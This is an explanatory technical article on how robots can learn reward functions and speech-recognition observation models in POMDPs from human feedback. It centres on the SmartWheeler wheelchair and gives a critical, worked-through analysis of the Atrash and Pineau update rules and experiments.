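# Learning unknown reward functions and observation models in POMDPs from human-robot interaction

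## What a POMDP is and which parts a robot may not know

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions when the true state is hidden and the only evidence about it is noisy. The model comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explained it to readers in artificial intelligence, and roboticists now use it for navigation, spoken dialogue and machines that work next to people. When a robot works next to a person, the hidden state is usually what the person wants. A designer can write down much of the model in advance, but the robot has to learn from each person the numbers that describe how much they mind a mistake and how often its sensors misread them.

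*A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters for Robot Interaction Management Systems* (Atrash and Pineau, 2010) describes the SmartWheeler, a speech-controlled wheelchair for people who would struggle with a standard electric one. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, a parser attaches a meaning, and a dialogue manager decides whether to move or to ask for more information. The dialogue manager can act on "stop" at once because it sounds like no other command, but "turn left" is harder because the recogniser easily confuses it with "turn right".

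Suppose the chair only ever has to choose between those two directions. Its POMDP then has these parts:

- The states $S$ are the possible hidden situations. There are two: the user wants to go left, or the user wants to go right.
- The actions $A$ are turn left, turn right, and ask again.
- The observations $\Omega$ are the recogniser's two possible outputs, "left" and "right".
- The transition model $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability of next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Asking leaves the user's wish as it was. After a turn the user forms a new wish, left or right with equal probability.
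- The observation model $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. After a question, the recogniser is right 85% of the time.
- The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$: +10 for the turn the user wanted, −100 for the wrong one, −1 for a question.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total over an unlimited future finite.

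The numbers come from the tiger problem, a standard test case that Kaelbling and colleagues work through. An agent stands before two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a prize, and can open a door or take a small penalty to listen. Replacing the doors with directions does not change the mathematics.

### The belief and the policy

The chair never observes the state, so it keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

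$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum uses the old belief and the transition model to predict the probability of each next state. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the observation was in that state, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Left and right start out equally likely, and the recogniser returns "left". For the state "wants left" the numerator is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, and for "wants right" it is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.85 in left. The chair asks again and the recogniser returns "left" again. The numerators are now 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief in left rises to about 0.97. If the second output had been "right", the two outputs would have cancelled out and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

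The transition model had no effect on that calculation because the user's wish did not change. If the user had a 5% chance of changing their mind between utterances, the probability of 0.85 would first fall to 0.815, and the second "left" would raise it only to about 0.96.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief. It doesn't need the rest of the history, because a correctly computed belief contains everything that past actions and observations reveal about the present state. The most likely state alone is not enough to choose the best action. That state is "wants left" after one hearing and after two, but the best action differs. After one hearing, the belief is 0.85 and turning left has an expected immediate reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, much worse than the −1 for a question. After two, the belief is 0.97 and the expected immediate reward for turning left is about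 +6.7.

Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best long-run policy for these numbers: keep listening until one side has come up twice more than the other, then act. With 65% accuracy in place of 85%, the required lead grows to five. The reward function matters just as much. If the user barely minded a wrong turn, say −2, then turning after a single "left" would be worth 8.2, against about 8.0 for asking once more, and the chair should simply go. (So a chair that asks a lot may have a bad microphone or a user who hates mistakes, and its behaviour alone may not settle which.)

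Solving a POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Exact solutions are out of reach for all but tiny problems. Even with a known model and a fixed number of steps, planning is PSPACE-complete (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*), so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable (*Belief-State Engine*, 2026). Point-based methods therefore approximate the solution. The value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, so the best achievable value is the maximum over many linear functions. A point-based solver computes good plans only at a finite set of beliefs and reuses them everywhere else. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) describes SARSOP, a state-of-the-art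 solver that searches for the beliefs an optimal policy would reach. Rough solutions are often good enough. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, got good performance on two test problems with around 200 belief points.

### Where the numbers come from

All of this assumes that the robot knows $T$, $O$ and $R$. For the wheelchair, $T$ is easy to specify, because we can reasonably assume that asking a question doesn't change what the user wants and that, after a completed turn, the user may give any new command. The reward of −100 and the observation probability of 85% are harder to know.

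Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision, so only the ratios between rewards matter. The −100 therefore means that a wrong turn is as bad as a hundred questions, a figure few users could confirm or correct. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that even designers often find it unintuitive to choose rewards that produce the desired balance between gathering information and acting, and that people's numerical feedback is often inaccurate. A user may know what the robot should do and still be unable to score what it did. Trial and error is also unattractive, because the robot would have to make a wrong turn with a person in the chair to learn the penalty.

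The observation model can also be hard to specify. Speech recognition accuracy varies with the voice, the microphone and the noise in the room, so a figure that fits one user may be wrong for the next. Atrash and Pineau point out that a user may also say "move" without giving a direction, which makes the intention unclear even when the transcript is perfect. They set the SmartWheeler's working parameters by labelling much of the training data by hand, running user tests and adjusting the result, which would take a lot of work to repeat for every new user.

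Both problems arise because logs never record a person's intention. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of robots in physical contact with people, lists latent intent and comfort among the quantities that are "noisy, time-varying, and person-specific". This makes the intention hard to estimate in the moment. It also makes the model harder to learn, because the simplest way to learn a probability is to count how often something happens, and the robot can't count intentions that were never recorded.

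### Counting, and why hidden states spoil it

Suppose for a moment that somebody did label every command with the user's true wish. Learning the recogniser's accuracy $\theta$ would then be bookkeeping. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a distribution over an unknown probability with density

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The two parameters act like counts of past successes and failures. A designer who expects 85% accuracy, and trusts that guess about as much as ten observed commands, starts from a prior of $\alpha = 8.5$ and $\beta = 1.5$. If the recogniser then gets six of ten labelled commands right, the posterior has $\alpha = 14.5$ and $\beta = 5.5$, with a mean of 0.725. A designer with no opinion might start from $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and would end at 0.58.

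The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two outcomes, with one count $\alpha_i$ for each, so it suits a recogniser with many possible outputs. These priors make estimates from small samples less extreme. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models for Robot Navigation*, give the example of a fair coin that comes up heads on its only toss. Frequency counting alone puts the probability of heads at 1, which implies that tails is impossible. Adding a prior worth one toss, split evenly between heads and tails, lowers the estimate to 0.75.

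Without labels, the log contains only the recogniser's "left" and not the wish that produced it, so we cannot tell which count to raise. We could split the count, 0.85 to one state and 0.15 to the other, but those weights come from the observation model that the counts were meant to estimate. The exact posterior has to average over every possible sequence of hidden wishes, about a million for twenty separate commands, so it no longer has the simple Beta form.

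Sometimes the data carry no information about a speech recogniser's accuracy. If the user wants left half the time and speaks once per wish, the recogniser returns "left" half the time whether its accuracy is 55% or 99%. Repeating each wish helps, because how often two hearings agree depends on the accuracy. At 85% accuracy they agree 74.5% of the time, but they agree equally often at 15%, so the agreement rate can't distinguish those two accuracies.

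### Expectation-maximization

The older of two standard remedies for this circularity is expectation-maximization (EM), which for models of this kind is usually the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess at the parameters and uses them to compute how probable each hidden state was at each step. It then re-estimates the parameters, treating those probabilities as fractional counts, and repeats the process with the new estimates.

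Suppose the wheelchair hears each of ten users' wishes twice, and the two hearings agree in eight cases. If the initial guess for its accuracy is 0.7, a matching pair is right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845 and contributes about 1.69 correct hearings on average, while a mismatched pair contains exactly one. The total is about 15.5 correct out of 20, which gives a new estimate of 0.776. The next round gives 0.838, and the estimates settle near 0.887, the value at which pairs agree 80% of the time. With an initial guess of 0.3, the estimates settle near 0.113, which fits the data equally well but describes a model in which "left" usually means right. With an initial guess of exactly 0.5, the estimate never changes.

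In larger models the hidden states form a chain, and Baum-Welch works through it forwards and then backwards so that later evidence can revise earlier guesses. For example, a robot that goes forward three metres and meets a wall has learned where it was three metres ago. Koenig and Simmons used Baum-Welch on the POMDP of an office delivery robot, Xavier, with 2,472 states in their simulated building. They found the method robust to the starting probabilities in their setting, though in general it guarantees only a local best fit. Getting enough data was a bigger obstacle, because models with more free parameters need more experience to avoid overfitting, and robots gather experience slowly. So they left some probabilities fixed and forced others to be equal, such as those of the left and right sensors.

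*Expert-Guided POMDP Learning for Data-Efficient Modeling in Healthcare* (Locatelli, Hommersom and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly plain EM does on very little data in a medical simulation. With three states, two actions and three records of five steps each, EM's transition model was off by 0.43 on the paper's distance measure. Adding pseudo-counts from an expert model cut that to 0.18. The "expert" was a model fitted to a larger sample from the same simulated patients, so this result probably overstates how much expert knowledge helps.

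More data is not always enough to learn the right parameters. Zhang and colleagues stress that a model can fit the observations well and still have the wrong parameters, and their conditions guarantee recovery of the right ones only up to a relabelling of the hidden states. A wheelchair needs the correct labels because they identify what each hidden state represents. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and constructs two POMDPs with different dynamics that produce the same distribution of observations under every sequence of actions, so nobody could tell them apart from actions and observations alone, however long the log.

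### Asking for the true state

The other remedy is to have someone label the hidden states. *Active Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup, 2005) assumes an oracle, in practice a person, who can reveal the true state on request, with some penalty for asking. Its algorithm, MEDUSA, keeps Dirichlet counts for each unknown transition and observation distribution. It uses them to sample a set of complete POMDPs, typically 20, and solves each with a point-based method. At every step, it picks one of these models at random, in proportion to its current probability, and takes the action given by that model's policy. It may then query the oracle to learn which state the robot left and which it reached. With this answer, MEDUSA increases the corresponding counts by a fixed learning rate, as if the states were observable. From time to time, it replaces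 the least probable model with a new one sampled from the updated counts.

On the tiger problem with every transition and observation probability unknown, 200 to 300 queries gave accurate parameters, but the reward reached its optimum only after about 2,000. Earlier methods that learn from raw experience needed one to ten million steps on problems of that size, though Jaulmes and colleagues say those methods had a harder task because they had no oracle. Two thousand is still a lot of questions to ask one wheelchair user about a two-state problem. Sharing counts between similar parameters speeds up learning, but too much sharing can leave the model unable to represent the true one. This happened on a 36-state navigation problem with over 9,000 parameters, where a version with eight shared sets of counts never earned a positive reward.

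Relying on an oracle is the method's weak point when the robot works with people. Jaulmes and colleagues defend it as a calibration step, since somebody usually helps set up a robot anyway. Atrash and Pineau reply that in human-robot interaction the state may be impossible to obtain or may be an abstraction that means nothing to the user, and that it is more natural to ask which action the robot should take.

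Neither EM nor MEDUSA learns the reward function. EM uses only actions and observations, and MEDUSA assumes the reward is known because it is "directly linked to the task". That assumption is reasonable for a robot crossing a building, but much less so for one that has to guess how its passenger feels about wrong turns. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by looking for rewards under which their actions would have been good choices. The person doesn't have to score anything, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that IRL is computationally demanding and that much of the work on it assumes a fully observable state.

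## Learning a wheelchair user's rewards from chosen actions

Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, tried to learn the SmartWheeler's reward function a year before their work on its observation model. They assumed the transition and observation models were known and looked for rewards that would make the chair act as its user wanted. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner never observes the state and keeps learning while the chair is in use.

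The rewards determine how often the chair asks questions. Atrash, Kaplow and colleagues (2009), in *Development and Validation of a Robust Speech Interface for Improved Human-Robot Interaction*, print a dialogue in which a student says "move backward" and the recogniser transcribes it perfectly, but the dialogue manager still asks for details. The student says "backward", gets the same question again, and says "backwards", after which the manager selects "drive backward". Png (2011) discusses a shorter version of this exchange in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDP-based Dialogue Systems*, explaining that several of the chair's commands are variations on "move backward" and that whether it should ask depends partly on the user's preferences. Some users may welcome the check, while others may find two questions about one short command infuriating. The POMDP represents this preference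 as the size of the penalty for asking a question.

### Why the oracle names an action

MEDUSA, the earlier algorithm from the same laboratory, queried an oracle that had to know the hidden state. In *SmartWheeler*, Pineau and Atrash call this a relatively strong assumption. They report that MEDUSA needed about 9,000 answers in a simulation where the chair had to find a caregiver moving around a building. That number seemed acceptable to them because a caregiver could carry a GPS receiver that would answer automatically, but no such sensor exists for what a wheelchair user wants.

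Atrash and Pineau therefore ask the oracle which action the robot should take. A user who shares control of the chair can easily indicate which way to steer, but would struggle to give the chair's exact position. During training sessions, an operator also stays nearby to monitor the chair and can stand in for the robot when it needs an answer, much as a human agent takes over from an automated phone line.

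An alternative is preference elicitation, in which people state numerically how much they value different outcomes. These can include outcomes they have never experienced, whereas a question about what to do now concerns their current situation. Atrash and Pineau cite psychological research showing that people's numerical answers are subjective and inconsistent, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues make a similar point about numerical feedback.

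Atrash and Pineau prefer to learn rewards rather than train the chair to copy the chosen actions, because they expect rewards to generalise better between similar users and similar tasks. What the chair has learned from earlier users can serve as the prior for the next one.

The method makes one demanding assumption, that the oracle and the robot hold the same belief. Suppose the user wants to go left and the chair has received only one unclear command. Given the chair's evidence, the right action is to ask again. But a user acting as the oracle knows where they want to go and would answer "turn left". Because such a user never recommends a question, the chair can't learn from their answers how much they mind being asked. An operator who sees only the recogniser's output would be a better oracle, because that person is uncertain about the same things as the robot.

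### The algorithm

Atrash and Pineau first scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This doesn't change any decision. It also adds the same number to every reward, but over an unlimited future every policy gains the same total from that addition. For the two-direction chair of the previous section, we can add 100 to each reward and divide by 110, which gives rewards of 0 for the wrong turn, 0.9 for the question and 1 for the right turn.

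The scaling lets Atrash and Pineau use the Beta distribution. They treat each reward as a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Replacing a fixed reward with a coin toss doesn't change the best policy, which depends only on the expected reward, $p$. Each unknown reward $R(s,a)$ then has a Beta distribution with two counts, $\alpha_0$ for outcomes of 0 and $\alpha_1$ for outcomes of 1.

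The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set the initial counts from a rough guess at the user's preferences.
2. Draw a value for every unknown reward from its Beta distribution, which gives a complete POMDP. Do this 20 times and solve each POMDP with a point-based method.
3. Ask the oracle for the right action, execute it, receive an observation and update the belief.
4. Check which of the 20 policies would have chosen the oracle's action, and update the counts once for each model that agreed.
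5. Every 1,000 steps, discard the three least likely models, draw three new ones from the current Beta distributions and solve them.

In step 4, an agreeing model $M$ with sampled reward $p_M^{sa}$ changes the counts for the chosen action $a$ in every state $s$:

$$\alpha_0(s,a) \leftarrow \alpha_0(s,a) + \lambda\, b(s)\,(1-p_M^{sa})$$

$$\alpha_1(s,a) \leftarrow \alpha_1(s,a) + \lambda\, b(s)\,p_M^{sa}$$

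Here $\lambda$ is a learning rate and $b(s)$ is the belief in state $s$. Suppose the counts $(\alpha_0, \alpha_1)$ for one reward are (2, 2), the learning rate is 1, the belief in the state is 0.8, and an agreeing model has a sampled reward of 0.7. Then $\alpha_0$ becomes 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.24 and $\alpha_1$ becomes 2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 2.56. The mean of the Beta distribution rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. A second agreeing model with a sampled reward of 0.4 would add 0.48 to $\alpha_0$ and 0.32 to $\alpha_1$, and the mean would fall to about 0.51. Models that disagree with the oracle do not change the counts.

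Atrash and Pineau don't define "least likely" in step 5. *A formal framework for robot learning and control under model uncertainty*, by Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup, describes a model's likelihood in MEDUSA as the probability of its parameters under the current Dirichlet distributions. The equivalent here would be to discard the models whose sampled rewards have become improbable under the updated Beta distributions.

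### Why this is a heuristic and not Bayes' rule

The robot sees neither the state nor the reward, so it cannot use the simple counting of the previous section, which would add one to $\alpha_1$ for each reward of 1. Instead, the update spreads a count over the states according to the belief, then splits it between $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ according to the model's existing reward. The oracle's answer affects the counts only by determining which models take part and which action's rewards they update.

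Bayes' rule would instead multiply the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the oracle's answer under that function. Ramachandran and Amir use Bayes' rule in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for problems with an observable state, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues approximate the posterior for POMDPs with weighted samples of whole models. Atrash and Pineau describe their rule as a kind of gradient update. They reason that a model that agrees with the oracle has captured something correct about the world, so its rewards should influence the direction of learning.

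The methods can differ widely on the two-direction chair. Suppose the chair is given the scaled rewards for a correct turn and a wrong turn, 1 and 0, and has to learn only the reward for a question, $q$. With a discount factor of 0.95, it should guess without asking if $q$ is below about 0.17, and ask once and then turn if $q$ is between about 0.17 and 0.72. If $q$ is between about 0.72 and 0.92, it should keep asking until one direction leads by two answers. Above about 0.92, it should wait for a larger lead.

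Suppose the oracle uses the original penalties, so its $q$ is 0.9. After one "left", it answers "ask again". Under Bayes' rule, this answer rules out every $q$ below 0.72. If the prior is a Beta distribution with counts (2, 2), the mean of $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Under Atrash and Pineau's update, about four of the 20 sampled models would give the same answer, and their average $q$ would be 0.82. A question has the same reward whatever the user wants, so the belief weights add up to 1. With a learning rate of 1, the counts become roughly (2.73, 5.27), which gives a mean of 0.66.

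The smaller step matters little because more answers will follow, but the weighting is more worrying. When the user has just formed a new wish and the chair has heard nothing, nearly every reasonable chair should ask, so about 19 of the 20 models would agree with an oracle that chooses to ask. This answer reveals almost nothing about $q$, but it adds 19 to the total count, while the informative answer after a single "left" adds only four. The uninformative answers keep the estimate near the prior mean and narrow the Beta distribution as if the chair had learned a lot.

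Repetition has a similar effect. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same belief, so a second identical answer changes nothing under Bayes' rule. But the counting rule moves the mean from 0.66 to 0.71, and further with each repeat.

The rule also wastes some informative answers. After a second "left", the oracle says to turn, which rules out any $q$ above 0.92. But the update changes only the rewards of the action the oracle chose, so the counts for the question stay the same.

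Replacing models should offset some of this, because the new models come from the updated distributions. If those distributions have moved in the right direction, more of the 20 models will agree with the oracle where it matters. The method plausibly improves the chair's behaviour, even though the final Beta distributions don't measure how certain the chair should be.

Even exact Bayesian learning would leave the rewards uncertain. On the original scale, waiting for a lead of two is the best policy for any question penalty from 0 to about 21, so no number of answers from this chair's oracle can distinguish a user who hardly minds questions from one who minds them twenty times as much as the example assumed. Atrash and Pineau accept this limit because they want a reward function that produces the oracle's behaviour, not necessarily the oracle's own function. Such a function is good enough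 while nothing else changes. If the chair gets a worse microphone, however, these two users need different policies, because the one who hates questions should settle for a smaller lead. Whether learned rewards generalise therefore depends on whether the chair has seen situations in which such users would choose differently.

### The wheelchair data

The full interaction manager is much larger than the two-direction chair, with 25 tasks that are each both a possible user intention and an action. Png's list includes "align to wall", "tilt seat backward", "set speed to fast" and "drive slowly two meters backward". The other four actions are questions. A general one asks the user to repeat the command, and the other three each ask for details of a movement, a hardware setting such as the seat's tilt, or a configuration setting such as the drive mode. With 25 states and 29 actions, the reward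 function has 725 entries.

Seven people each worked through 20 to 25 tasks from the Wheelchair Skills Test, a standard clinical test of how well people handle a wheelchair. For each task, the participant gave the chair a spoken command, and a handcrafted POMDP chose the response. The log of these sessions contains 263 phrases with the selected actions.

Atrash and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, although they report 19 to 22 tasks per person. The participants were healthy university students, and the chair stayed still while a screen showed its simulated state. After a five-minute introduction, the students chose their own words without knowing the recogniser's 61-word vocabulary. The recogniser got 63.6% of words wrong on average, compared with about 16% in an earlier trial where people read commands from a script.

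The manager nevertheless selected the correct task 67% of the time, averaging 1.82 commands per task. One informative word was often enough. When one student said "Let's move towards the wall and end up parallel to the wall", the transcript was mostly nonsense, but it contained "wall", and the manager correctly chose to align the chair to the wall. Results varied widely between people, from 95% of tasks correct for one student to 29% for another, who spoke in long sentences like the one quoted above. Two students had accents that the recogniser handled badly, and Atrash and colleagues think customising the system for each speaker could greatly reduce the number of questions.

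With 263 phrases for 725 rewards, Atrash and Pineau had to simplify. They assumed that they knew the rewards for correct and incorrect tasks, which left 100 rewards for questions. They then tied these into three groups, so that the algorithm had only three numbers to learn:

- the cost of the general question;
- the cost of a specific question that suits what the user wants, such as asking for a direction when the user wants to move;
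- the cost of a specific question that doesn't suit it, such as asking about the drive mode when the user wants to move.

Only relative rewards matter, so the rewards for correct and incorrect tasks can be fixed as the ends of the scale. The penalty for asking a question then reflects how much questioning the user would tolerate to avoid a mistake. However, this gives every mistake the same penalty. Driving slowly when the user wanted to go fast is penalized as much as driving forward when the user wanted to stop, and a real user would surely disagree.

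The algorithm went through the log repeatedly, which added to the counts without adding new speech. If each step used one phrase, it had gone through all the data nearly four times before it first replaced any models. Atrash and Pineau gave the planner 10 minutes to solve the sampled POMDPs and averaged the results over five runs. To isolate the effect of learning, they let the algorithm consult the oracle at every step. No user would tolerate that many questions, and the experiment doesn't show how few answers the method needs.

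### Two descriptions of the oracle

Atrash and Pineau don't make it entirely clear who or what answered those questions. They first say that they used the recorded actions as the oracle, but two paragraphs later they say that the oracle was a "ground truth" POMDP, which returned the action that its own policy chose for its current belief. Perhaps the log supplied the speech and the POMDP supplied the answers, but they don't reconcile the two descriptions. A later overview of the project, *On the design and validation of an intelligent powered wheelchair*, supports the second description. In it, Pineau, Atrash and colleagues cite the 2009 paper for their learning method and say that they obtained the learning results with a simulated user.

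On either description, a POMDP chose the actions, not a person. The handcrafted POMDP selected the recorded actions while the students were talking, so an algorithm that learned from them would learn the designers' view of how often to ask, and would also learn from the cases where the chair picked the wrong task. A ground-truth POMDP gives more consistent answers and makes the result easy to check, but its rewards don't come from the students either. The students contributed realistic speech, but nobody recorded how much each of them minded being asked a question. The experiment can therefore test whether the algorithm recovers the behaviour of a known model, which is a necessary step, but not whether the chair learns what a particular user prefers.

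Atrash and Pineau also built the prior from the true model, adding Gaussian noise to its values and converting the results into initial counts. They intended this to represent a designer's rough model of the world, and they describe the prior as relatively uninformed. But nobody would have a new user's true model to add noise to. A real wheelchair would need a prior based on earlier users or a designer's guess, and either could be wrong in a systematic way that random noise doesn't imitate.

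To measure progress, Atrash and Pineau stopped every 1,000 steps and simulated another 1,000 in which the oracle chose the actions. They counted how often the sampled models would have chosen the same actions. They used this policy agreement instead of comparing the rewards directly, which would be misleading because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

Agreement rose during learning, and Atrash and Pineau conclude that "learning is clearly occurring", but the learned models still differed from the oracle on most steps. They say the very limited data hurt performance, and they expected more user experiments and a better prior to help. The small data set may not be the whole explanation, because the algorithm had only three numbers to learn and an oracle that answered every time. A rule that gives the most weight to the least informative answers could also have held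 agreement down. The experiment does not compare the algorithm with an exact or sampled Bayesian posterior, which would separate the two causes.

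## Learning how a wheelchair mishears its user

The reward-learning algorithm treated the SmartWheeler's observation model as known, but that model may not have fit a new user's speech. Atrash and colleagues calculated some of its probabilities from the trial with scripted commands, where the recogniser made far fewer errors than when people chose their own words. When they did, the error rate ranged from 39% for one speaker to 99% for another. Some errors reversed the meaning of a command, as when the recogniser turned "descend the curb" into "ascend the curb".

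In *A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters*, Atrash and Pineau assume the rewards and transitions are known and learn the observation model instead. As before, the algorithm samples 20 models, solves them, queries an oracle for the right action and updates its counts using the models whose solutions give that action.

### What changes in the algorithm

A recogniser can return many different outputs, so a Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta distribution. Each state $s$ has its own Dirichlet, with a count $\alpha(s,z)$ for every observation $z$. To build a candidate model, the algorithm draws each state's observation probabilities from that state's Dirichlet.

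The oracle no longer has to share the robot's belief or even use a POMDP, so it seems the wheelchair user could be the oracle. But a user who already knows where they want to go could make the chair overestimate how well it hears. In the two-direction chair with its original rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, turning after one hearing is the best policy only if the recogniser is right more than about 96% of the time. A user who answers "turn left" as soon as they have spoken agrees only with models that would turn this early, so the counts would move towards near-perfect hearing. If the real accuracy were 85%, the chair would learn to stop asking and would get 15% of its turns wrong.

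For each model $M$ that agrees with the oracle, the update is

$$\alpha(s,z) \leftarrow \alpha(s,z) + \lambda\, f(z)\, \Pr\nolimits_M(z \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } z$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $f(z)$ is a frequency correction, equal to 1 minus the share of all observations so far that were $z$.

Suppose the recogniser has three outputs, and half of everything it has returned so far was "left", 30% was "right" and 20% was "stop". With a learning rate of 1, one agreeing model changes the counts for the state "wants left" like this:

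| Observation | Old count | Model's probability | Correction | Addition | New count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 6 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 6.35 |
| "right" | 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 3.175 |
| "stop" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The estimated probability of hearing "left" barely moves, from 0.600 to 0.601, even though the model puts it at 0.70.

### What the update leaves out

Working through the published formula turns up some problems that Atrash and Pineau don't discuss. (Their program may have differed from the formula they printed.)

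The update does not include the latest observation. Apart from a tiny change in $f$, the additions in the table are the same whether the chair has just heard "left" or "stop". What the chair hears can otherwise affect the counts only by changing which models agree. The update also omits the belief, which Atrash and Pineau had used in their reward-learning rule to decide which states' counts to change, so it changes every state's counts at every step. When a user says "stop" and the oracle stops, nearly all the sampled models will agree because the command is so distinctive. Each of them then also adds its probabilities for the turning commands, however poor those are.

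MEDUSA, the group's earlier algorithm, has an update that uses both missing pieces. When MEDUSA doesn't query its oracle, Jaulmes and colleagues have it add only to the counts for the observation the robot just received, dividing the addition between the states according to the belief. For example, if the robot first hears "left", its models put the accuracy at 85%, and the learning rate is 1, the update adds 0.85 to the count for hearing "left" when the user wants left and 0.15 to the count for hearing "left" when the user wants right. The counts for hearing "right" stay the same. The update is circular in the same way as expectation-maximization, but it does count what the robot heard.

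The omission matters because the oracle's answers give only limited information about the recogniser. On the two-direction chair, waiting for a lead of two is the best policy for any accuracy between about 83% and 96%, so an oracle would give the same answers throughout that range. The recorded speech could narrow the range, because two hearings of the same wish agree 72% of the time at 83% accuracy and 92% of the time at 96%.

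As with the rewards, Atrash and Pineau accept any observation model that leads to the oracle's policy, even if the model is inaccurate. In some problems the inaccuracy is harmless. Png simulated an assistant that helps people with dementia wash their hands, and replaced its observation probabilities with random ones. The average return was 16.9 with the random probabilities and 16.5 with the correct ones, a difference well within the sampling error. On the wheelchair, an inaccurate model could matter when a new user inherits it. If that user minds wrong turns more than the previous one, the best policy for an accuracy of 83% may differ from the best policy for 96%.

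### The frequency correction

With 85% accuracy, the two-direction chair asks about 2.7 questions for every turn, so a policy that only asked questions would match the oracle on 73% of steps without ever moving the chair. Atrash and Pineau worry that learning could settle on models like this, which repeat the most common action. They intend the correction to put more weight on models that are right when a rare action comes up.

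However, the formula counts observations rather than actions. It corrects each observation separately at every step, whichever action the oracle has just chosen, so agreeing about a turn carries no more weight than agreeing about a question. To fix this, we could multiply the whole update by 1 minus the share of steps on which the oracle chose the current action. Agreement about a turn would then count roughly three times as much as agreement about a question, and the model's ratios between the observations would stay the same.

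The printed version changes those ratios. Suppose every agreeing model were exactly right, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The additions would be in the ratio 0.35 to 0.175 to 0.04, which would move the estimate towards about (0.62, 0.31, 0.07). The algorithm would then draw new models from the shifted counts and apply the correction again. A model with the shifted probabilities would move the estimate further, towards (0.53, 0.37, 0.10). Only the agreement check can stop this drift, and only once the shifted models lead to different actions from the oracle's.

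If all observations are equally common, $f$ is the same for each of them and the problem disappears. The problem gets worse when a user has strong habits. Suppose the user of the two-direction chair wants to go right 80% of the time and the true accuracy is 85% for both commands. Even if every agreeing model were exactly right, the correction would pull the estimated accuracy towards 93% for "left" and 70% for "right", so a false "left" would seem twice as common as it is (30% instead of 15%). The chair would then need to hear "left" four times in a row to be 95% sure that the user wants to go left, instead of the three it needs with the true probabilities, so it would be slower to take the rarer turn.

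### The experiment

Atrash and Pineau reduced the interaction manager to seven actions to save computation. Six control the chair (move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, turn around and stop), and the seventh asks for more information. The rest of the set-up followed the reward-learning experiment, with a handcrafted POMDP as the oracle at every step and 1,000-step tests to measure policy agreement. The results are averages over 10 runs of 50,000 steps each.

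They also used parameter tying to speed up learning. They don't list which parameters they tied, but Png explains how tying can work for the larger, 25-task version of the chair, which has 625 observation probabilities. Based on data from 15 people, the probability of correct recognition was about 0.97 for distinctive phrases such as "avoid obstacle". For phrases that resemble others, such as "drive slowly backward" and "drive slowly forward", it was about 0.32 or 0.19. Png ties all the probabilities of 0.97 together, so that hearing one distinctive phrase correctly raises the estimate for all of them.

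Atrash and Pineau report that the POMDPs learned. But they set the initial counts "in proportion to the ground truth distribution", and a Dirichlet distribution with such counts already has the true probabilities as its mean. If this description is literal, only the individual samples drawn from the prior were off at the start. The match may have been inexact, though, since they call the prior a very rough approximation.

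Agreement with the oracle could then rise without the algorithm learning anything about the recogniser. As the counts grow, the distribution narrows and new samples fall closer to its mean. For a recogniser with two outputs and a mean accuracy of 0.85, the standard deviation is about 0.11 when the counts add up to 10 and about 0.01 when they add up to 1,000. An update that added counts in proportion to the existing estimate would produce the same narrowing. A prior fitted to a different speaker would test this better, because the estimates would have to move towards the truth.

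### A belief against a fixed window

For comparison, Atrash and Pineau trained support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that learn a boundary between categories of examples. This approach is model-free because the SVM chooses an action directly from recent history, without estimating what the user wants. Its input was a window of the last two or four pairs of an action and the observation that followed. Training on longer windows took too much computation. Atrash and Pineau report that the SVMs had difficulty learning the task, which they attribute to the fixed window.

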